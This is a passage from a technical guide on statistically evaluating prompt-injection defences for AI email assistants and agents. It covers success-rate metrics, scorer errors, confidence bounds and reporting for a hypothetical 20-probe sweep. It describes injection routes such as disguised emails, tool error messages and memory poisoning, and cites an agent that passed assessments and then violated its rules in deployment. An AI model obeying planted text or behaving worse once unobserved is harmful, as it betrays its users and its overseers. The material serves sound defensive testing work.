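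Zheng and Yang's system, Continuity, checks that each action carries a valid chain of approvals from its origin to its execution. They created 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each, for 2,560 attacks in all. Continuity allowed no harmful effects, while the best of the incomplete versions they compared it with allowed them in 65.6% of the attacks. These were conformance tests, which check whether code follows its own rules, and they don't present the results as an estimate of how often a real attack would succeed. The 20 variations also give less evidence than 20 separate attacks would, because deterministic code tends to treat all the variations alike.

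The three events don't suit every attack goal. If the planted text makes the model write in a summary that the user has approved the invoice, there is no tool call to admit. The tester has to check the text on the user's screen and treat that statement as the effect.

A count of successes can also hide differences between failed attacks. In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, one assistant obeyed a hidden line of text and three warned the user about it. The attack would count as a failure against every assistant except the one that obeyed, although a warning is better for the user than silence. Other tests define success more strictly. In the large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met conditions for hiding it from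 the user. Counting the harmful action alone would have given the same success rate or a higher one.

### Counting attempts

A tester who tries each case several times can calculate the success rate over attempts or over cases. The pooled rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The case rate is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

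| | Successes in each case | Pooled rate | Case rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Application B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20% | 100% |

Applications A and B have the same pooled rate, but A has one serious weakness, which its developer might be able to fix, while a persistent attacker succeeds against B every time.

Public competitions often publish success rates pooled across all attempts. In the competition on indirect injection, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised You'd Never Know* confirms that these figures cover every attempt, including failures by beginners and by people still working out what to try. A rate of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that 99.5% of the scenarios were safe. The participants could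 also see the full conversation, an advantage most real attackers lack.

If every attempt has the same chance of success, `p`, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in `k` attempts is

`1 − (1 − p)^k`

With a 5% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds about 40% of the time. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *CORTEX*, estimate this chance with a method called pass@k, which comes from tests of code-writing models. If a tester made `n` attempts at a case and `c` succeeded, the estimate is

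`1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

where `C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose `b` items from `a`. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of `k` attempts that contain a success. With two successes in ten attempts, for instance, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

The tester should calculate this for each case and then average the results. Using a pooled rate instead can give a badly wrong answer. For example, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5. If all scenarios were equally hard, the formula would predict 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others, and more attempts add little in scenarios where attacks almost never succeed.

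Attempts in an adaptive attack are not independent, because each one builds on the results of earlier ones. AutoInject's 260 attempts at a case are one search, so the tester should count them as one trial with one result. The tester should also report the limit of 260, since a longer search might have succeeded.

A tester can repeat the whole search from the beginning to see how much the result depends on luck. *Divide and Inject* (2026), a paper on injections split into fragments, ran each of two search methods three times on four models. Across the three runs, the success rate of its own method had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 1.9 to 5.8 points for the other method. Every run used the same 81 pairs of user task and attacker goal. The paper notes that this measures variation between searches and can't show how well the attack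 works on new tasks. The 243 searches for each method and model still cover only 81 cases.

A developer can use both fixed probes and adaptive searches. A fixed set of probes is easier to repeat and shows whether a new version of the application is worse than the previous one. An adaptive search, which NIST recommends, shows what a determined attacker might achieve.

An adaptive search can find the same weakness many times. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that a larger number of successful attacks may just be one attack repeated. Testers can account for this by grouping the successes by strategy and reporting the number of groups.

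### Controls

If no attack succeeds against a defended application, the result is hard to interpret without several other runs. The most obvious is to repeat the same probes against the same application with its defense switched off. If no attack succeeds there either, the defense had no working attacks to stop, as in the workspace setting of the Progent test.

The tester also needs to check that the agent can do what the attacker wants, by giving it the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request with the defense off. If an agent can't find an account number and mail it when its user asks, a failed injection shows only that the agent can't do the task. Probes that fail this check should stay in the record but not count as evidence of resistance.

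Running each task without planted text has two uses. It gives the utility score, and it shows how often the success test goes off when nobody has attacked. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, used such a check on two small Qwen models. The models had to summarize documents containing planted instructions, such as one to write the answer in emoji or in another language. A program looked for the emoji or the foreign text, and a judge model handled the types of attack that left no such obvious sign. Biswas then gave the models the same documents without any injection and subtracted that rate:

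`rate due to the injection = rate with injection − rate without injection`

If 12% of the answers contained emoji with the injected instruction present and 4% did without it, the injection accounts for about eight percentage points. If the injection instead asks for a random account number, that number should almost never appear in runs without the injection. If it appears more often, the test is probably faulty, for example because the number was left over from an earlier run. Restoring the inbox, the records and the agent's memory before every run prevents such leftovers.

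Technical failures, such as a blocked response, a timed-out connection or a reply that arrives cut off, need their own column in the results. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that testing software routinely records such runs as failed attacks, and confirmed this in their own evaluation of PyRIT, a widely used toolkit. This error makes the target look safer than it is. It may also hide the worst cases, because a provider is more likely to block a response when the attack was working.

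Suppose a sweep of 20 probes has four successes, 13 failures and three timeouts. Recording the timeouts as failures gives a success rate of 20%, but if all three attacks would have succeeded, the rate would be 35%. The tester can rerun the three probes if the rule for reruns was set before the sweep began and applies to every timeout.

### When the scorer is wrong

Noumi and colleagues once used a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks because it searched the responses for a harmful phrase. When they read the responses, they found that most were refusals that quoted the phrase. Eric had the same problem on a smaller scale. One of the three-turn attacks matched the marker only because the model quoted it while refusing.

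Such mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Let `π` be the true success rate, `η` the scorer's sensitivity (the share of real successes that it flags) and `φ` its false-positive rate (the share of failed attacks that it flags). Then

`share of flagged successes that are real = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)`

Noumi and colleagues estimate that simple pattern-matching scorers have a sensitivity of about 90% and a false-positive rate of about 30% against modern models. With a true success rate of 5%, 1,000 attempts would give these results:

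| | Attempts | Flagged as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack really succeeded | 50 | 45 |
| Attack really failed | 950 | 285 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 |

Only 45 of the 330 flagged successes, about 14%, are real. A tester who trusted the scorer would report a success rate of 33%, more than six times the true rate.

If the tester knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate from the flagged rate, `f`:

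`f = πη + (1 − π)φ`

`π = (f − φ) / (η − φ)`

Here the formula gives (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05, or 5%. To estimate the error rates, a person has to label a sample of transcripts from the same target. The correction is very sensitive to mistakes in those estimates. If the false-positive rate were 28% instead of 30%, the same flagged rate would imply that about 8% of attacks had succeeded. The formula can also give a negative answer, which means the estimates are wrong or chance has distorted a small sample. It can't identify which of the 330 flagged attempts succeeded.

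A second scorer can help to find the real successes among the flagged attempts. Noumi and colleagues consider a judge model that reads only these attempts and has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It raises the share of flagged successes that are real from 14% to 57%. However, it also rejects about seven of the 45 real ones, so the two scorers together catch 76.5% of real successes, down from 90% with the first scorer alone.

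This calculation assumes that the scorers make independent mistakes. If both use the same model with different prompts, they are likely to misjudge the same responses, so the second adds little. An injection could also hijack the judge, so Noumi and colleagues recommend giving it the transcript marked as data, though adaptive attacks have beaten such markers in other settings.

Checking effects with a program avoids most of these problems. A refusal may quote the account number, but it won't put a message in the outbox. A program can still miss a real success, for example if it searches for `48213977` and the assistant mails the number with spaces between the digits. A tester should read the transcript of every flagged success and at least some of the failures. A sweep of 20 probes is small enough that the tester should read them all.

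### A score sheet with 20 probes

A hypothetical sweep tests two versions of the email assistant that use the same model, tools and test data. In the model-only version, one model reads everything and chooses every action. The planner-based version uses the plan-then-execute pattern, with a runtime monitor that blocks unplanned tool calls. The model that carries out the plan can still request tool calls, including harmful ones.

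The tester writes four probes in each of five categories and runs each probe once on each version. Each probe in the last category needs two sessions, because the attack succeeds only if the stored instruction causes a harmful action in the second. Programs determine all the results by checking the tool calls and the outbox, and the tester has read every transcript.

| Category | Probes | Model-only: harmful effects | Planner-based: harmful proposals | Planner-based: blocked | Planner-based: harmful effects |
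|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command in an email | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email disguised as a required step | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obfuscated text in a document | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction in a tool's error message | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction to save to memory | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The attack success rate of the model-only version is 6 out of 20, or 30%. For the planner-based version, it is 0% if the tester counts effects and 10% if the tester counts proposals. The 0% rate is the right one to compare with 30%, because the model-only version has no monitor and all six of its harmful proposals took effect. With so few attempts, the true rates could be quite different from these figures.

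The probes are paired, since both versions faced the same 20. That lets the tester compare the results probe by probe:

| | Planner-based: harmful effect | Planner-based: no harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model-only: harmful effect | 0 | 6 |
| Model-only: no harmful effect | 0 | 14 |

The 14 probes that harmed neither version can't show which one is safer, and the difference between the versions comes entirely from the other six. Some of the 14 may have been too weak to work on anything. The four plain commands, for example, may show only that the model has learned to ignore crude instructions.

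Before crediting the planner with those six, the tester should check that the planner-based assistant read the planted text each time. If it had stopped early in four of the runs, only the other two would have tested the design. The score sheet should therefore record whether the assistant reached the text in each run, and how many user tasks each version completed when there was no attack.

In both runs with a blocked call, the model followed the attacker's text, and only the monitor prevented harm. The tester could repeat those two probes with a goal that the plan already allows, such as changing the text of a message the user asked the assistant to send. The monitor would then have no unplanned call to block.

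## How much confidence can a small sweep support?

In the 20-probe score sheet, none of the attacks had a harmful effect on the planner-based email assistant, while six did on the model-only version. These counts only estimate each version's true attack success rate, the share of attacks that would succeed in an unlimited number of similar probes. Twenty probes are enough to suggest that the planner-based version is safer against attacks like these, but far too few to show that attacks on it rarely succeed.

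### Zero successes in 20 probes

Suppose every attack has the same chance of success, `p`, and no result affects another. One attack fails with probability `1 − p`, so `n` attacks all fail with probability

`(1 − p)^n`

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. To get an upper bound, the tester finds the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

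`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For 20 probes, the bound is 1 − 0.861, or 13.9%. An application with a higher rate would pass the sweep less than 5% of the time. The 13.9% is a one-sided 95% upper bound. The 95% is how often the method gives a bound at least as high as the true rate, not the probability that this assistant's rate is below 13.9%.

The rule of three approximates the bound as `3/n` after `n` probes with no successes. It works because `ln(1 − p)` is close to `−p` when `p` is small, and `ln 0.05` is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule gives 15% for 20 probes, which is close enough, but 75% for four, which is much too high.

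The score sheet has only four probes in each category. If none of the four succeeds, the exact 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 52.7%. For example, no instruction saved to memory caused a harmful action, but if half of all such attacks worked, four in a row would still fail about 6% of the time. With five categories, there are also five chances for a bound to be too low. The tester can have 95% confidence that all five bounds hold by calculating each at 99% confidence, which raises the 52.7% bound to 68.4%.

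### What a vulnerable application can pass

The same formula shows how often an application with a known weakness would pass.

| True attack success rate | Chance of passing 20 probes | Clean probes needed for a bound below this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A 20-probe sweep will usually expose an application if one in five attacks succeeds against it. If only one in 100 succeeds, the application has an 82% chance of passing. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, a developer needs to run 299 independent probes and have all of them fail.

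By the formula for repeated attempts, `1 − (1 − p)^k`, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. The tester therefore needs about as many probes to rule out a 1% success rate as an attacker needs to exploit one. But an attacker can send 300 invoice emails for almost nothing, while the tester has to write, run and check every probe.

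### Intervals for six successes in 20

For the model-only version, the tester needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. With `s` successes in `n` probes, the textbook formula for a 95% interval is

`s/n ± 1.96 × √[(s/n)(1 − s/n)/n]`

For six successful injections in 20 probes, the 95% Wald interval is 9.9% to 50.1%. With no successes, the term under the square root in its formula is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly mean that 20 probes had proved the assistant perfectly safe.

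Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. When they applied the formula to a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some intervals went above 100% and others had no width. In simulated tests with known true rates, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian method did well even in the smallest tests.

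The Wilson interval is

`[s + z²/2 ± z√(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)`

where `z` is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This is roughly like adding two successes and two failures to the results, which moves the estimate toward 50% and prevents the width from ever being zero.

| Method | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 9.9% to 50.1% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 14.5% to 51.9% | 0% to 16.1% |
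| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 11.9% to 54.3% | 0% to 16.8% |

The upper limits for 0 of 20 are higher than 13.9% because they come from two-sided intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Intervals in a report should be labeled as one-sided or two-sided.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson method to the exact method, which tends to give wider intervals than necessary. Kaur asks for the exact method in safety reports. The choice makes little difference here, and for a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is a better mistake than one that is too narrow.

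In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate, based on simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results. If a sweep has no successes, every new sample contains only failures, so the basic bootstrap also gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

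Arawjo's free software, evalstats, automatically picks a suitable method but reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would analyze the full sweep but none of the four-probe categories. The cutoff is a judgment, but four probes are plainly too few. On the model-only version, three of the four attacks through a tool's error message succeeded, compared with none of the four plain commands. If the two categories were equally effective, a difference at least this large would have a 14% chance of occurring, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The tester has a reason to write more error-message probes but can't yet conclude that error messages are a more dangerous route than plain commands.

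### Comparing the two versions

The tester can learn more by comparing the versions probe by probe. Only six probes had different results on the two versions. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of those six would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that all six would favor the same version is

`2 × (1/2)^6 = 1/32 ≈ 0.03`

This calculation is the exact McNemar test, and 0.03 is its p-value. Arawjo recommends a slightly less cautious version, called mid-p, which gives 0.016 here. Both are below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant.

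The size of the difference is much less certain. The observed difference is 30 percentage points. To calculate the interval, evalstats uses a method by Bonett and Price that first adds one imaginary probe in each version's favor. The interval is about 5 to 50 points, so the planner-based design may prevent half of these attacks from having a harmful effect, or only one in 20.

The p-value could also change if the tester repeated the sweep, because a model's output varies from run to run.

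| Probes that harmed only the model-only version | Probes that harmed only the planner-based version | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

One different result could raise the p-value above 0.05. The last row shows what would remain if the planner-based assistant had stopped before reading the planted text in four of the six runs and the tester had excluded those runs.

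Counting harmful proposals instead of effects also weakens the comparison. The planner-based version had two, with a Wilson interval of 2.8% to 30.1%. If both came from probes that also harmed the model-only version, the versions differ on only four probes and the p-value is 0.13. The sweep then provides little evidence that the model resists injection any better in the planner-based version, as expected given that both versions use the same model.

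### Similar probes count for less

All these calculations assume independent results. But a tester often writes one attack template and rewords it several times, so if the template fails, all of its versions may fail for the same reason.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, `ρ`. It is 0 if results from the same template are unrelated, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With `m` probes per template, the sweep is worth roughly

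`effective number of probes = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]`

With four probes per template and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so 20 probes are equivalent to about eight independent ones. Putting eight into the formula for a clean sweep gives an upper bound of 31%.

Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate, because the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials. A better method, the beta-binomial model, gives each template its own success rate and lets those rates vary around the average, `p`. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all four probes from one template fail is

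`(1 − p)(2 − p)(3 − p)(4 − p) / 24`

A sweep is clean only if this happens for all five templates. Setting the fifth power of the expression equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 26%.

| Correlation | Effective number of probes | Bound from the shortcut | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.25 | 11.4 | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 31.2% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 45.1% | 45.1% |

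The tester can't estimate the correlation from the clean sweep, because all 20 attacks could fail at any level of correlation. The model-only results give a rough estimate. Attacks on that version succeeded 0, 2, 1, 3 and 0 times in the five categories, and a standard calculation from these counts puts the correlation at about 0.28. Five categories are too few for a reliable estimate, but a correlation of 0.28 would put the planner-based version's bound at about 20%.

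The comparison between the versions is also weaker because the six probes on which they differ come from only three categories. If each category counted as a single result, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)^3 = 0.25.

Large benchmarks have the same problem. The original AgentDojo has 629 security cases but only 27 attacker goals, so each goal appears in about 23 cases. If results for cases with the same goal had a correlation of even 0.1, the 629 cases would provide only about as much information as 195 independent ones. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that took the groups into account produced intervals with the right coverage.

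Running each probe several times doesn't solve this, because the results of repeats are usually more alike than those of rewordings. If the tester ran each of the 20 probes ten times and the repeats had a correlation of 0.8, the 200 runs would give only about as much information as 24 independent ones. Repeats are still useful for measuring how often one particular attack works.

Kaur shows how repeated sampling can make a published result hard to interpret. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what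 a user would experience.

### What larger test sets can show

Kaur examined eight widely used safety test sets in July 2026. Most contain requests for harmful content, while XSTest measures unnecessary refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. None of them tests prompt injection, but the confidence calculation depends only on a set's size, so it shows what a prompt injection sweep of the same size could establish. The table includes five of the eight and assumes independent results.

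| Test set | Items | Upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

Several hundred independent probes can support a claim that fewer than 1% of similar attacks succeed, but not a claim that fewer than 0.1% do.

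Kaur's main argument is that a clean result can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the rates in question. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an application's attack success rate is `p` or half of `p`. A clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by

`[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n`

If an application's attack success rate is either 30% or 15%, and both seem equally likely at first, 20 probes with no successful injection make 15% about 49 times as likely as 30%. Starting from even odds between 1% and 0.5%, the same result makes the lower rate only 1.1 times as likely. It would take 138 probes without a success to make 0.5% twice as likely as 1%, and 458 to make it ten times as likely.

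When attacks rarely work, a single success can be stronger evidence about the success rate than a sweep with no successes. Suppose a developer is trying to tell whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%. One success in 20 probes favors the higher rate by a factor of 1.8, while no successes in 20 favors the lower rate by a factor of only 1.1. With 20 probes and one rate twice the other, a single success is the stronger evidence whenever the higher rate is below about 3.5%.

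Comparing two versions of a safe application takes far more probes. If an update cut the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test the size of AdvBench would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the tester would need about 3,679 probes for each version. Kaur assumed these rates, and few developers know their own true rates well enough to plan a test this way.

### An attacker looks for the exception

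Every bound so far applies only to new probes that resemble the tested ones. An attacker has no reason to use similar probes and can keep searching for one that works.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the planner-based assistant's defenses. A sweep of 20 randomly chosen wordings would miss it 99.8% of the time, and the average attack success rate would be 0.01%. An attacker who found that wording could reuse it with a success rate near 100%, so the average, though accurate, would be a poor measure of the risk to the assistant's users. Nasr and colleagues found gaps of this kind in practice, with adaptive attacks raising success rates from near zero to above 90% for most of the defenses they tried.

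More probes of the same kind don't show how an application handles other kinds of input. Kaur argues that a clean result limits the success rate only for the kinds of input tested, unless the tester has a reason to think other inputs behave the same way. Kaur also found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

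A tester can instead run an adaptive search for attacks that work. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a runtime monitor this way. The monitor checks whether the user's request authorizes each tool call and where the call's data came from. Their search tried to make an agent act outside its authority on 30 targets and never succeeded. If the targets were independent, the upper bound on the search's success rate is 9.5%. That bound applies only to searches like this one, which they describe as reduced in scale, so an attacker with more time might succeed more often.

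The bound looks weak beside those for some fixed tests.

| Result | Upper bound if cases were independent | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| PACE: 0 of 30 targets | 9.5% | Adaptive search at reduced scale |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser: 0 of 129 scenarios | 2.3% | Anthropic's own test |
| PlanGuard on InjecAgent: 0 of 1,054 cases | 0.28% | Fixed attacks |

PlanGuard has the lowest bound because it was tested on the most cases, but nobody revised those attacks to get around it. The PACE result may be better evidence about a determined attacker, even though its bound is over 30 times as high.

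How much a failed search proves also depends on how well the search distinguishes vulnerable applications from acceptable ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a search succeeds against 90% of vulnerable applications and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed search multiplies the odds that the application is acceptable by nine. If the search instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable applications, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. A tester can estimate a real search's success rate against vulnerable applications by running it on applications with known weaknesses.

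A complete search counts as one trial, so an expert who revises a text 100 times can't use `n = 100` to calculate the bound. That would give 3% and make the application look far better tested than it is. A second trial would require a fresh start, ideally with a different person.

Passing a test also doesn't show that a system will stay safe afterward. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (October 2026), Singh proved that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until a system has passed before attacking it. In Singh's demonstration on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent passed all 48 assessments, but violations then occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with an injection and in none of 191 without one. Singh's evaluator only observes the agent at work, while a sweep supplies its own attacks, so a sweep could catch the same injection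 before release. It would still miss an attack invented later.

Singh concludes that monitoring has to continue after a system passes. In a live test, a monitor shut the agent down once violations became too frequent. This reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, partly because the agent attempted only about half of the tasks.

### What a report should state

Published results often lack the numbers needed for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine documents from leading AI developers and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how closely the trials were related. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. The PACE abstract gives its result as 0/30, so readers can calculate the bound.

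A report on the planner-based email assistant should name the exact versions and dates, then give at least the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Five categories with four fixed texts each, not revised against this assistant |
| Trial | One run of one probe |
| Result | 0 harmful effects and 2 harmful proposals in 20 trials |
| Valid trials | Number of runs in which the assistant read the planted text, and number of technical failures |
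| Upper bound on harmful effects (one-sided, 95%) | 13.9% if the probes are independent, 26% with a correlation of 0.5 within each category |
| Upper bound for each category | 52.7% |
| Evidence that the probes can work | 6 harmful effects in 20 trials on the model-only version |
| Comparison | 6 probes favor the planner-based version and none the other; exact p-value 0.03, assuming independent probes |
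| Utility | Share of user tasks completed without an attack, for both versions |
| Adaptive search | None |

The tester should also choose the main comparison before the sweep starts. Otherwise, someone could compare the versions in ten ways and report only the comparison with a p-value of 0.03.

Some claimed rates are too low for any sweep to support. Kaur calculates that if the true rate were either one in 100,000 or half that, even 100,000 clean, independent trials would not double the odds in favor of the lower rate. A developer who claims a rate this low should name the other evidence for it, such as a proof that the monitor blocks every unplanned call and an inspection showing that the deployed code meets the proof's conditions.
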